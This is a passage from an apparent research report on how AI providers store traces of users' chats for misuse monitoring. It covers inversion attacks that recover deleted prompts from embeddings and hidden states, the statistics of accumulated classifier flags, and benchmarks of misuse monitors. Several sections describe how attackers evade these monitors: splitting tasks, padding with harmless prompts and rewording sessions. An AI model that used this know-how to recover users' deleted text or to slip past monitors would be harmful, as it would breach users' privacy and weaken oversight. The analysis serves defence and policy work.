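The health figure is alarming, but part of it may come from stock phrases. A language model can predict much of a phrase like "What are the symptoms of..." without any embedding. The experiment did not include a run without the embedding, so the size of this effect is unknown. Elaasar and Lopes recommend that companies give stored embeddings the access controls and retention limits that suit the original text.

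Training the attack on OpenAI's model took about 61 hours on five graphics cards. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) avoids training a new attack for each embedding model. Its method, ZSInvert, uses an ordinary language model to generate possible continuations of a sentence and keeps the 30 versions whose embeddings are closest to the stolen one. This took about 30 seconds per email on one card.

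The wording that ZSInvert produces is rough. An email congratulating someone on a promotion to "MD" came back as garbled English that still included the congratulations, the promotion and "MD". When Zhang and colleagues tested the method on real emails from the failed energy company Enron, GPT-4 judged that over 80% of the reconstructions leaked some information about the original. That is a low bar, but it is a useful measure here because a thief could learn from even a garbled reconstruction that a user had asked about an illness.

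A provider could make inversion harder by using a private embedding model. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) compared earlier inversion attacks and found that each needed either access to the embedding model or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. It also showed that an attacker can sometimes identify a hidden embedding model from the documents that a search system returns. This method wouldn't help much against a misuse monitor, which doesn't answer searches. It also works only if the model is on the attacker's list of candidates, so it couldn't identify a truly private one.

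*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a way around this problem called vec2vec, a program that translates embeddings from an unknown model into those of a model the attacker can use. It doesn't need examples of the same text embedded by both models, because different models tend to arrange texts in similar patterns. During training, vec2vec learns translations that look like real embeddings from the second model, preserve the distances between texts, and return to the original embeddings when translated back.

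After translation, ZSInvert extracted some information from as many as 80% of 50 Enron emails for some pairs of models. Jha and colleagues tried to infer diseases from patient records by comparing each translated embedding with the embeddings of 2,673 disease descriptions. When the two models had different underlying designs, the ten closest descriptions included a correct one for 9% to 36% of records. With direct access to the original model, the figure was 76% to 100%. Keeping a model private therefore gives some protection, but not enough for a provider to treat a leak as harmless.

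The translator needs many embeddings to learn from. In one test, 50,000 from the unknown model worked almost as well as a million, while 10,000 were barely enough to learn anything. A large chatbot provider would soon store more than 50,000. The type of text may be a harder obstacle for an attacker. Jha and colleagues trained the translator on embeddings of the same kind of text from both models, Wikipedia-based questions and answers. A database of flagged prompts contains quite different text.

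### Hidden states

As a chatbot's model processes text, it also computes *hidden states*, lists of numbers that each represent a token and what came before it. These can reveal even more than an embedding. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in standard language models, two different prompts produce different final hidden states, except for a vanishingly small set of model parameters that ordinary training never reaches. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with the same state.

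The SIPIT algorithm recovers a prompt from its hidden states one token at a time. It tries possible first tokens until one produces the observed first hidden state, keeps that token, and moves on to the second. For a ten-token prompt and a vocabulary of 32,000, it needs at most 320,000 tries, whereas guessing the whole prompt at once could take 10⁴⁵. In a test on 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average.

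SIPIT needs the model and the hidden state at every position. The proof implies that the final state alone identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues left an efficient way to recover it from that state to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise states that there is a single correct answer but that it is difficult to compute efficiently.

Recovering text from one final state is much less exact. *Rep2Text* (2025) trained a model to do this and scored its output by word overlap with the original. The score fell from 0.46 for 16-token texts to 0.30 for 128-token texts. A separate score for getting the topic right was still 0.68 at 256 tokens.

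A provider that deleted a chat but kept its hidden states, perhaps in a cache or to train a new classifier, would effectively still have the chat. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that hidden states should be subject to the same legal duties as the prompt.

### Probabilities, scores and labels

Classifier outputs range from long lists of probabilities to a single word, and the risk depends heavily on which of these the provider keeps.

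To choose each next token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) showed that another model can reconstruct the prompt from these probabilities. For a 32,000-token vocabulary at 16 bits per probability, one full list of them takes up 512,000 bits, about 42 times as much as the 768-number embedding. Someone who can see only the model's replies can still recover a hidden prompt by querying the model repeatedly to estimate enough of the probabilities.

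Lists from several successive tokens reveal more. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) trained an attack on 16 steps of output. When they gave it 32 steps, its recovery rate rose by 5 to 27 percentage points.

These attacks don't work on a single safety score, such as a 0.83 probability of fraud. The score is one number, while the attacks use tens of thousands of next-token probabilities. Those probabilities also depend on many details of the prompt, because the details help predict the next word, whereas a fraud classifier learns to discard anything that doesn't affect whether a message is fraudulent. An attacker can also keep querying a live chatbot about its hidden prompt, but can't run new queries on a conversation once its text has been deleted and only the score remains.

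Anthropic's classifiers are language models, so they compute a probability for every token in their vocabulary before they answer. If a provider logged all of these probabilities each time, someone could recover a good part of the conversation from the log. For enforcement, the provider needs only the one or two probabilities that correspond to the classifier's verdict.

A detailed log might contain one probability for each of 10 harm categories, which is more information than the single score but less than the full list. At 16 bits each, the ten numbers hold at most 160 bits, which in theory is nearly enough to encode the phishing prompt. Reconstructing the prompt would still be very hard, because the classifier has discarded most of the wording. No published work appears to have tested such an attack.

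The ten probabilities are better for checking a guess. Someone who suspects what the user typed can run it through the same classifier and see whether all ten match to the last digit. Two different prompts would rarely agree that closely. Rounding to two decimal places makes this check mostly ineffective for ordinary messages, since millions of them would score 0.00 in every category. A single score rounded to two decimals has 101 possible values, or 6.7 bits, only slightly more information than the label.

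### Three ways a record can leak

An attacker may want to reconstruct the user's words, infer a sensitive fact, or confirm a guess about what the user wrote. The table compares how useful three kinds of record would be for each aim: an embedding of one short prompt, the six-field sample record from the bank email, and a year of labels with the time of each message.

| Record | Reconstructing the text | Inferring a sensitive fact | Confirming a guessed text |
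|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of a short prompt | Often possible | Easy if the prompt is about something sensitive | Nearly certain with the same embedding model |
| Sample record | Not possible | Suggests the user wanted a phishing email | Weak |
| Year of timestamped labels | Not possible | Strong, especially about habits and crises | Strong if a conversation drew several flags |

The sample record lists "Fraud (phishing)", level 2, on 14 October. Someone who stole it could ask a language model to write the prompt behind it, and the result would be fluent and believable but invented. The real prompt could have named a bank, a courier or a tax office, and nothing in the record shows which. The invented prompt would itself be dangerous if somebody presented it as a recovered message.

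A year of labels doesn't help recover a message's wording either, although together the labels can hold more information than the embedding. Someone who sends ten messages a day produces 3,650 labels a year, which can hold about 19,400 bits in total but no more than 5.3 bits per message. If 99% of the labels are "no harm", the whole year's labels carry only about 500 bits.

An attacker can infer that a user asked about depression without inverting the embedding of the conversation, by embedding the word "depression" and measuring how close the two embeddings are. Jha and colleagues did this with diseases. The sample record makes the inference easier still because it includes the category. The inference may be wrong, as it is for the bank's security trainer.

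Over a year of labels, the timestamps can reveal more than the categories. A timestamp recorded to the second holds up to 16.4 bits (log₂ 86,400), three times as much as the label beside it. The timestamps could show when a user sleeps, which days she never works and when she moved to another time zone. If four self-harm labels appear between two and four in the morning over ten days, followed by a month with no labels, a reader would suspect a crisis that no single label could have suggested.

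This assumes that the provider keeps a label for every message. If it kept only flags, most users would have an empty record, and three flags a year would reveal little about someone's routine. Storing the date instead of the exact time, as the sample record does, removes the night-time pattern but leaves the ten-day cluster.

How well a label confirms a guess about the deleted text depends on the alternatives. Suppose the trainer's manager finds 20 saved prompts and wants to know which one caused the flag. The label identifies the prompt if one asks for a phishing email and the other 19 are about spreadsheets, but it doesn't help if all 20 ask for phishing emails.

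A sequence of labels is more distinctive than a single label. An investigator with a copy of a 12-message conversation could run each message through the classifier versions named in the log and compare the results, in order, with the logged labels. If five messages had received different kinds of flags and all five matched, a coincidence would be unlikely. Outsiders usually can't run a provider's private classifiers, so this threat comes mainly from the provider's staff, or from a court that orders them to check.

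Embeddings are the best of the three for confirming a guess. Morris and colleagues assume that an exact match identifies the text, because two different texts very rarely share an embedding. Confirming a guess also works on long documents, for which inversion is weak. Like a text fingerprint, an embedding could therefore show which employee pasted a confidential memo into a chatbot, even if the employee had changed a few words first.

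### Noise, rounding and fewer numbers

The simplest way to protect embeddings is to add a small random amount to each number before storing it. Morris and colleagues measured how this noise affected search quality, meaning how well the embeddings still find related texts, and the BLEU score of reconstructed text. BLEU rates from 0 to 100 how many short word sequences a reconstruction shares with the original. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 cut the BLEU score from 80 to 10 and reduced search quality by only 2%. Ten times as much noise made the embeddings useless for search.

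That looks like an excellent trade-off, but the attack had not been trained on noisy embeddings. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, designed an attack that accounts for this noise. They explained that Vec2Text struggles when every embedding is noisy because it compares two embeddings that each have their own random errors. As the guess improves, those errors drown out the small differences that should guide the last corrections. Their attack cleans both embeddings before comparing them, using a network trained to remove noise without clean examples.

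With noise of 0.01 added to GTR embeddings, the new attack reached a BLEU score of 49, while Vec2Text trained on noisy embeddings scored 19. On clean embeddings, Vec2Text scored 63. On a collection of toxic prompts, probably the closest match to what a misuse monitor would store, the scores were 72 with noise and 81 without. Noise makes the text harder to recover, but an attacker who prepares for it can overcome most of that protection.

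Adding the same noise to every part of an embedding may also remove useful information unnecessarily. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) proposes choosing what information to protect and finding the parts of the embedding that reveal it. Across six datasets, this method leaked less private information and kept the embeddings more useful than two standard methods did. It should work well for hiding names, which a misuse monitor rarely needs, but hiding that a prompt concerns malware would defeat the purpose of storing the embedding.

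A provider could also round the numbers in an embedding. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* proposes a defence based on rounding and reports that it works against Vec2Text. Given what happened with noise, a provider should want to see this defence tested against an attacker who trains on rounded embeddings. Another reason for caution is that even at one bit per number, a 768-number embedding holds 768 bits, over four times what the phishing prompt needs.

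Many companies round a model's parameters to save memory, which is different from rounding the stored embeddings the model produces. Nikolaou and colleagues still recovered every token from models with parameters rounded to four bits. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) likewise found that rounding parameters to four or eight bits barely affected how well an attacker could recover text from a model's internal states.

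Storing fewer numbers has a similar problem. An embedding cut to 64 numbers at 16 bits each would hold 1,024 bits, which is still enough for a short prompt, and it would probably distinguish similar topics less well. In Elaasar and Lopes' tests, text was easiest to recover exactly from the OpenAI embedding, which has 1,536 numbers. But the models differed in many other ways, so the tests can't show whether its size was the reason.

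### Encryption and not storing embeddings

Ordinary encryption protects embeddings from someone who steals the database without the key. But the provider must decrypt the embeddings to compare a new request with old ones, and anyone with access while they are decrypted can copy them.

*Homomorphic encryption* avoids this step by letting a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, but it can be slow. In *Encrypted Federated Search Using Homomorphic Encryption* (2025), a search of three small databases of crime reports took about 20.5 seconds, compared with 0.17 seconds without encryption. That time may not be typical, because *A Unified Benchmark for Privacy-preserving Vector Search* (2026), which compared four ways of protecting such searches on the same data and hardware, concluded that early prototypes had been misleading about encrypted search.

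Speed aside, homomorphic encryption mainly protects data from a company that runs the search for someone else. If the AI provider holds the key to its own embeddings, its staff can still decrypt and invert them. The encryption would be more useful if the customer held the key, as in the customer-held storage schemes from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Defence | Measured protection | Lost usefulness |
|---|---|---|
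| Noise of 0.01 | BLEU falls from 80 to 10 against the original attack, but only from 63 to 49 against one that expects noise | 2% of search quality |
| Rounding the embedding | Reported to work against Vec2Text, doubtful against an attacker who adapts | Depends on how coarse the rounding is |
| Fewer numbers | Unclear | Probably worse at separating similar topics |
| Homomorphic encryption | Hides embeddings from anyone without the key | About 120 times slower in one small prototype |
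| Not storing embeddings | No embedding left to invert | Can't compare new requests with old ones by meaning |

Not storing embeddings is the only one of these defences that also works against the provider's own staff. But it hinders monitors like Brown and colleagues', which rely on embeddings to connect related requests.

A provider could reduce the risk of deleted text being recovered by keeping only the number of each request's cluster. With 10,000 clusters, that number holds at most 13.3 bits, so it can't contain the prompt. The provider could still see that two accounts had made requests in cluster 4,071, but it couldn't regroup the requests later if the clusters proved to be poor.

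The provider would also have to keep the centre of each cluster to sort new requests, which is safe only when the cluster is large. The centre of a single-request cluster is that request's embedding, and an attacker could invert it like any other. The provider should therefore delete the centres of very small clusters when it deletes the text, even though a new and unusual attack would start out as a very small cluster.

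## How much misuse can be detected from stored scores alone

Labels and scores reveal much less about a deleted conversation than an embedding does, but they are also weak evidence of misuse. A single fraud flag could come from a fraudster or from a bank's security trainer. A provider that keeps only scores therefore needs many flags from an account before it can act. The number needed depends mainly on how much more often the classifier flags abusers than everyone else.

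### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose a classifier flags 2% of an ordinary user's sessions and 6% of the sessions of a slow abuser, someone who spreads misuse thinly among normal use. These rates are invented, but they are plausible for an abuser who is careful. The standard way to combine many weak clues is to add up *log-likelihood ratios*. After each session, the provider adds this number to the account's total:

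$$\ln\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{abuser})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{ordinary user})}$$

A flag adds ln(0.06/0.02), or about 1.10. A session without a flag is slightly more typical of an ordinary user, so it adds ln(0.94/0.98), or about −0.042. About 26 unflagged sessions cancel one flag.

On average, the abuser's total rises by 0.06 × 1.10 − 0.94 × 0.042 ≈ 0.027 per session, while an ordinary user's total falls by about 0.019.

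The provider also has to allow for how rare abusers are. If 1 account in 100,000 is abusive, the odds against an account being abusive start at about 100,000 to 1, and ln 100,000 ≈ 11.5. An account's total must therefore reach 11.5 before the account is as likely to belong to an abuser as to an ordinary user. At 0.027 per session, that takes about 430 sessions, or 86 days at five sessions a day. By then the abuser has about 26 flags, and an ordinary user with the same number of sessions has about nine.

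With a 30-day window, the provider sees only 150 sessions, and the abuser's average total is about 4.0. The probability of abuse is then

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{11.5-4.0}} \approx 0.06\%$$

This is about 55 times the starting probability but far too low to justify a ban. An abuser would need 16 flags in those 150 sessions for the probability to reach 50%. The expected number is nine, and the chance of getting at least 16 is about 2%.

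A low total can still help a provider decide which accounts to monitor more closely. With its Astra model, OpenAI is more conservative toward accounts it assesses as higher risk. A provider could similarly send new sessions from an account with a total of 4.0 to a slower, more careful monitor, which would inconvenience an innocent user very little.

The result depends heavily on the gap between the two flag rates. If the abuser is more careful and the classifier flags only 3% of their sessions, the average gain falls to 0.0022. It then takes about 5,200 sessions to reach even odds, or nearly three years at five sessions a day. If the classifier flags the abuser at the same 2% rate as everyone else, the scores provide no evidence of misuse, however long the provider keeps them.

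Scores work much better against someone who breaks the rules openly and often. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) found that Anthropic's classifiers flagged 31% of conversations in a group involving unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. If a classifier flagged 31% of one user's sessions and 2% of everyone else's, that user's total would reach 11.5 after about 19 sessions, or four days, even though most of those sessions would go unflagged.

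Someone who uses the service once a week is much harder to catch. The 430 sessions needed at the original 6% rate would take more than eight years, longer than Anthropic's seven-year maximum for keeping scores.

More detailed labels can make detection faster. If one category of flag appears in 1 ordinary session in 10,000 and 1 abusive session in 100, each flag adds ln 100, or about 4.6, to the log-odds of abuse, so three within 200 sessions are enough to reach even odds. A provider that merged this category with common spam flags would lose most of that evidence.

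The provider also needs to know how many sessions the classifier didn't flag. Twenty-six flags in 430 sessions are suspicious, but an ordinary user would get the same number in 1,300 sessions. Anthropic's seven-year rule covers the scores of flagged chats, so unless the company also keeps a count of each account's total use, it would have trouble interpreting the older flags.

### How many ordinary users would cross the line

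An ordinary user's total tends to fall, but an unlucky run of flags can push it up. Ville's inequality, which *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) uses for a different detection problem, limits how often this happens. For an ordinary user, the chance that the likelihood ratio ever reaches 1/α is at most α, even if someone checks it after every session.

A total of 11.5 corresponds to a ratio of 100,000, so at most 1 in 100,000 ordinary accounts will ever reach it. With 10 million accounts, the provider could flag up to 100 innocent users, about as many as the abusers it is looking for. If it waited for a total of 16.1, the odds would be 99 to 1 in favour of abuse, and at most one innocent user in about 10 million would ever be flagged, but the average abuser would stay undetected for another 34 days.

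This guarantee assumes that the classifier flags no ordinary user more than 2% of the time. The bank's security trainer might have a rate of 6% because of her job. Suppose that for every abuser there are 100 people like her, such as fraud investigators and crime novelists. Their scores have the same pattern as the abuser's, so no threshold can separate them, and only about 1% of people with that pattern are abusers. Collecting more scores would only make the provider more certain that her flag rate is 6%. A reviewer who read one of her conversations might see within a minute that she isn't an abuser.

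### When one session resembles the next

Adding up the ratios assumes that sessions are *independent*, meaning that once we know whether the user is an abuser, a flag in one session doesn't help us predict a flag in the next. Real sessions are rarely independent, because people often work on the same project for days.

If all five of a day's sessions always got the same result, they would provide only as much evidence as one session. The abuser would then need 430 days to reach even odds instead of 86. For weaker correlation, a common approximation for the number of independent sessions is

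$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the actual number of sessions, $m$ is the number in each related group and $\rho$ is the correlation within a group. With five sessions a day and a correlation of 0.5, three sessions are worth about one. The abuser would need roughly 260 days, and a 30-day window would provide evidence worth 1.3 instead of 4.0.

A provider that ignores the correlation between sessions will count the same evidence several times. For example, eleven flagged sessions in a row raise a total from zero to 12.1, and the trainer could run that many in three days of work on one staff drill.

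*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) uses a similar test to detect a rise in safety failures after an AI system is deployed. The proof shows that false alarms stay limited even when failures aren't fully independent, as long as the chance of another failure, given everything that has happened so far, never exceeds the assumed rate. The trainer's sessions break this condition too. Just after one session on the drill is flagged, the chance that the classifier flags the next might be 50% instead of the assumed 2%.

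A provider could count at most one flag per day or per project. This would protect the trainer from a sudden jump in her total, but it would delay detection of someone who sent fifty malicious requests in an afternoon.

### What expiry costs

If flags have a half-life of $h$ days, the provider multiplies the old total by $2^{-1/h}$ each day and adds the new day's evidence. The abuser in the example gains about 0.134 a day, so the average total eventually levels off near

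$$S_{\max} \approx \frac{0.134\,h}{\ln 2}$$

| Half-life | Highest average total | Time for the average to reach 11.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 5.8 | Never |
| 60 days | 11.6 | More than a year |
| 90 days | 17.4 | About 140 days |
| 180 days | 34.7 | About 105 days |
| 1 year | 70.4 | About 94 days |
| No decay | No limit | 86 days |

With a half-life of less than about two months, the average abuser never reaches even odds of being detected. Lengthening the half-life beyond that soon makes little difference, since a 180-day half-life delays detection by less than three weeks compared with keeping every flag at full weight. Deleting each score after exactly 90 days would leave the abuser's average total at 12.0, just above the detection threshold.

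In this example, storing scores for years is hard to justify for someone who uses the service every day. It matters more when the person uses the service rarely or the classifier flags only slightly more of their sessions than expected.

Decay can also help detection, because it reduces the weight of old evidence of innocence. Without decay, an ordinary customer's total would be about −103 after three years. If a thief then took over the account and behaved like the slow abuser, the total would take about 860 days to reach 11.5. With a 180-day half-life, it would take about 240 days.

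Another solution is to never let the total fall below zero, so that a long innocent history can't hide a change in behaviour. This gives up the 1 in 100,000 guarantee, because an ordinary account gets another chance to cross the line by chance each time its total returns to zero. Every ordinary account would cross it if it stayed open long enough.

During the two months of attacks on their clustering monitor, Brown and colleagues found that ambiguous examples could stay in a cluster's memory too long and cause many false positives. They responded by removing duplicates and showing the reviewing model only the most suspicious examples.

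### What old scores can't do

Scores can't connect the parts of a divided task when each part looks like ordinary work, as in the earlier example of questions about a company's weaknesses and its detection tools.

A provider also can't run a better classifier on deleted text. Suppose that on day 30 it introduces a classifier that still flags 6% of the abuser's sessions but only 0.5% of ordinary ones. If it kept the text, it can rescore all 150 sessions at once. The abuser's average total becomes 14.3, which puts the probability of abuse at about 94%. If it kept only the old scores, it starts from 4.0 and needs another 78 sessions, or about 16 days.

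A delay of 16 days is tolerable, but the example assumes that the old classifier already detected some of the misuse. If it had missed that kind of misuse completely, the provider would have to gather all its evidence from new conversations, and it would never find an abuser who had already stopped.

Past classification errors are also hard to correct without the text. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with résumés, security-related programming questions, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. A provider that still had the text could find the game conversations and remove their flags, but one that had only a label such as "violence" would have to keep the false flags or discount the real ones too.

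Changing the classifier also causes problems for later scores. Suppose the provider switches to a more sensitive version that flags 4% of ordinary sessions but still adds 1.10 to the total for each flag. An ordinary user's total would then rise by about 0.004 per session instead of falling. At five sessions a day, the average ordinary account would reach 11.5 in about 19 months.

To prevent this, the provider has to work out how strongly a flag from each version indicates misuse. It can measure how often each version flags ordinary users by running the old and new versions side by side for a few weeks before switching. It is harder to measure how often each version flags abusers, because confirmed cases are rare. The provider would probably need to keep the text of some of those cases to test later versions, so even a system based on scores works better with a small archive of conversations.

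### Experiments with monitors that remember

No published experiment appears to have tested misuse detection from stored scores alone over several months. The closest experiments test monitors that retain information from earlier sessions, and most of these monitors keep some text.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a set of dangerous biology and cybersecurity questions that leading models refuse to answer. Simulated attackers tried to get the answers by asking a series of harmless-looking questions. A monitor scored each of a user's 10 to 400 prompts and kept the text of up to 30 of the highest-scoring ones. A language model then read those prompts together and decided whether the user was harmful.

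The results are given as AUC, the chance that a monitor ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. With Llama-3-70B reading the text, the AUC rose from 0.71 for separate prompts to 0.86 for users. With a smaller model fine-tuned on these attacks, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Scores helped choose which prompts to keep, but the monitor's verdict still required the text.

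A simpler monitor that kept only the most recent prompts did badly when attackers added harmless questions, because these pushed earlier evidence out of its memory. The same tactic raised the false positive rate of the monitor that kept the 30 most suspicious prompts.

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) found that a monitor with the full text did not do best. The experiment used 26 attacks and 28 harmless scenarios, each spread over a few dozen sessions. The same Claude model judged them from one session at a time, from the full text of every session, or from 50 messages that a program had selected as the most suspicious.

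On the original attacks, the single-session judge caught 26, the full-text reader caught 23, and the reader with 50 messages caught 25. Azarafrooz then had another model reword the sessions that looked harmful on their own, until as many as possible passed the single-session judge. On this harder set, the single-session judge caught 14, the full-text reader caught 13, and the reader with 50 messages caught 19. The full text fitted easily into the model's context window, but the full-text reader seems to have missed the few suspicious messages among the many that looked authorised.

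This shows that keeping everything isn't enough if the monitor reads it badly. It doesn't show that text is unnecessary, since the best method also read text. The full-text reader still caught five of the 12 attacks that the single-session judge missed. The exact numbers may not mean much, since they come from only 54 scenarios and one family of models.

Isak and Dressman provide the closest comparison between derived data and text. Their Magnet detector, which uses a yes-or-no list of capabilities, caught 75.0% of attacks, while a detector that kept the text of the 20 most suspicious messages caught 72.0%. When the attacker repeated one session's messages 25 times, the text detector's rate fell from 59% to 43% because the copies crowded out other evidence, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%.

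A list of capabilities is much more informative than a severity score, though, so this is only weak evidence for keeping bare scores.

Brown and colleagues' clustering monitor comes closest to accumulating scores the way the worked example does. It adds up the highest suspicion scores in a cluster of related requests, and if the sum is large enough, the language model reviews the stored text.

| Experiment | What the monitor kept | Detection | False positives |
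|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues (2025) | Text of up to 30 prompts per user | AUC of 0.86, up from 0.71 for separate prompts | Higher when attackers add harmless prompts |
| Azarafrooz, harder set | 50 selected messages | 19 of 26 attacks | 3 of 28 harmless scenarios |
| Azarafrooz, harder set | Full text | 13 of 26 attacks | 7 of 28 harmless scenarios |
| Isak and Dressman | Yes-or-no list of capabilities | 75.0% of attacks | About 4%, if half the scenarios were attacks |
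| Brown and colleagues (2026) | Embeddings, scores and suspicious text | 65.8% of attack campaigns | 1.47% of harmless conversations |

These false positive rates are far too high for automatic bans. If 1 account in 100,000 were abusive and a monitor wrongly flagged 4% of the others, it would flag about 4,000 innocent accounts for each abusive one. Even a rate of 1.47% would give about 1,470. An operator could still use the monitors to select cases for a second check, or to block single requests as the clustering monitor does.

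Performance also depends on how much harmless traffic surrounds an attack. With ten harmless conversations for each attack conversation, the clustering monitor caught between 81.1% and 87.2% of campaigns, with false positive rates of 2.35% to 3.09%. With a hundred, it could still catch 85%, but its false positive rate rose to 4.30%. A monitor that scored each conversation separately had a false positive rate of 9.01% at the same detection rate. Real misuse is probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred.

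*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) reports how many attacks a monitor catches while keeping false positives below 10%. It avoids F1, a common measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, because F1 is higher on a test set full of attacks than it would be in real traffic.

They also measured whether the first alarm came after the agent's first harmful step but no later than the completion of the attack. None of the 17 monitor configurations timed alarms well for attacks that the user had split into parts, even though some were good at telling harmful conversations from harmless ones. The test used single conversations, so it doesn't cover slow misuse. But accumulated scores have an obvious timing problem, because a total that takes 86 days to cross the threshold may correctly identify an abuser only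 after the misuse is over.

### Summaries as a middle option

A written summary can record that a user asked about remote access in one session and about security alerts in another, without keeping every word. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues explain in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* why Anthropic started using summaries alongside classifiers. A request for Claude to click a button on a website could be part of a software test or of a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks, and a classifier that reduces each request to a number can't distinguish the two.

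The system works in two stages:

1. A model condenses each interaction, which may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a few hundred. It records what the user wanted and what happened.
2. A model reads up to hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report gives a level of harm and cites typical interactions.

Anthropic staff compared the first-stage summaries with the originals and judged 96% of them accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether something was harmful. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions didn't specifically list such attempts. A fixed set of score categories could easily have missed them.

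The remaining errors could matter over a long period. If 4% of summaries were not accurate enough, a user with 150 sessions would have about six such summaries on file. Sumers and colleagues don't publish a detection rate or a false positive rate for the whole system, so nobody can compare it directly with the monitors in the table.

Anthropic also doesn't use the summaries in place of the text. If a report suggests a violation, reviewers read the cited prompts and a random sample of others. If the text had been deleted, they would have to rely on the summary without being able to check it.

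Clio finds patterns across many accounts by summarising each conversation, grouping similar summaries using embeddings, and describing each group. For general research, Anthropic removes groups that contain too few accounts or any private information. Anthropic skips those protections for safety work so that authorised staff can trace a group back to its accounts.

In one case, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Tamkin and colleagues report that no individual conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but an investigation showed that the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them. An accurate classifier would have given each conversation a score of zero.

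Clio costs about $49 to run on 100,000 conversations. It looks for patterns across many conversations, so it is much less useful for rare cases, such as one person making a single extremely dangerous request. Anthropic doesn't automatically ban accounts based on a Clio group, and staff can read the conversations in the group before they act.

Stored summaries would solve part of the problem with old scores. A provider could run a new classifier on last year's summaries, or search them for a combination nobody had thought to look for at the time. It would still miss details the summaries left out, such as an odd file name.

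Storing summaries reduces privacy. A 300-token summary can hold about 5,100 bits, nearly a thousand times as much as a label with a category and severity. For a short chat, the summary could be longer than the original and reveal everything in it. Anthropic sensibly applies the same access controls to summaries as to the text. A provider that promises to delete conversations should arguably also delete their summaries on the same date.

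### The study that is missing

No public study appears to compare stored scores with full text over the same long period. Anthropic argues that effective detection requires stored data, but in its announcement of customer-held storage it didn't report how much misuse a monitor would miss with scores alone. OpenAI hasn't published such a comparison.

A useful study would follow one set of accounts for a year and give each monitor a different record of them. One monitor would get a single running total, and another would get dated scores with their categories and classifier versions. Others would get capability lists, summaries, 30 days of text or the whole year's text. All the monitors should use the same underlying model, so that any difference in results comes from the records.

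Hired testers could play the abusers, some working daily and others once a week. They should know how the monitors work and be free to adapt. The ordinary accounts should include many security trainers, novelists and fraud investigators, because a useful monitor must distinguish abusers from people who discuss similar subjects for legitimate reasons. The researchers should also replace the classifier halfway through, since any provider that keeps scores for years will replace its own.

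The main result would be the share of abusers each monitor caught at the same false positive rate per account, and how much harm those abusers had done before being caught. Lower false positive rates take more accounts to verify. To be 95% confident that a monitor wrongly flags fewer than 1 account in 100,000, researchers would need to test it on about 300,000 ordinary accounts with no false alarms. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take only about 3,000 accounts, which is a more realistic start.

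A provider could test this on a smaller scale with data it already has. Anthropic, for example, may keep both the text and the scores of flagged chats for up to two years. It could give one group of reviewers only the scores and another group both the scores and the conversations, then compare their decisions. The comparison would probably understate how much the text helps, because Anthropic normally deletes unflagged chats much sooner, and those include the harmless-looking pieces of misuse for which the text should matter most.

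## Whether a banned user can contest a score when the text is gone

Companies pay security testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. Suppose a freelance tester in the Netherlands used a chatbot on five such jobs between February and June 2024, and each time the provider's classifier flagged one conversation as "cyber misuse, level 2". The provider keeps flagged text for two years and scores for seven, the maximum periods Anthropic allows itself. By 1 December 2026, when the classifier flags a conversation from a sixth job, the provider has deleted the text of the first five but still counts their scores. The new flag raises the tester's total from 10 to 12, the threshold at which the provider's software closes his account.

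If the ban had come in January 2026, a reviewer could have read all five of the old conversations. Once a flag's text expires, a reviewer can no longer check the score against it, though the score can remain for another five years.

Evidence in the tester's favour may disappear much sooner than the flagged chat. He might have pasted a client's signed permission into a separate, unflagged chat and deleted it when the job ended. Anthropic would ordinarily delete that chat from its servers within 30 days, about 23 months before the flagged one. It may keep chats longer "to resolve disputes", but this dispute began after the text was gone.

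### What each side can still check

| Question | The tester | The provider's reviewer | A court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the December conversation break the rules? | Yes, if he can export it | Yes | Yes, if either side produces it |
| Which flags counted towards the ban? | Yes, if the provider gives him the records | Yes | Yes |
| Did the software add them up correctly? | Only if the provider explains the weights and threshold | Yes | Yes |
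| Did the 2024 classifier often misjudge security testers? | No | Only if the provider kept test results for that version | Only if those results exist |
| What did he type in 2024? | From memory or his own copy | No | Only from his evidence |
| Did he have a client that week? | Yes, from contracts and invoices | Only from what he sends | Yes |

The contracts are probably his best evidence. If all five flags were raised during paid jobs, his explanation becomes much more believable. The contracts can't prove it, though, because someone could test one bank with permission while attacking another.

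### Getting the scores

The tester first has to learn that the 2024 flags exist. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles him to a copy of the personal data the provider holds about him, and a Dutch case suggests this includes moderation labels.

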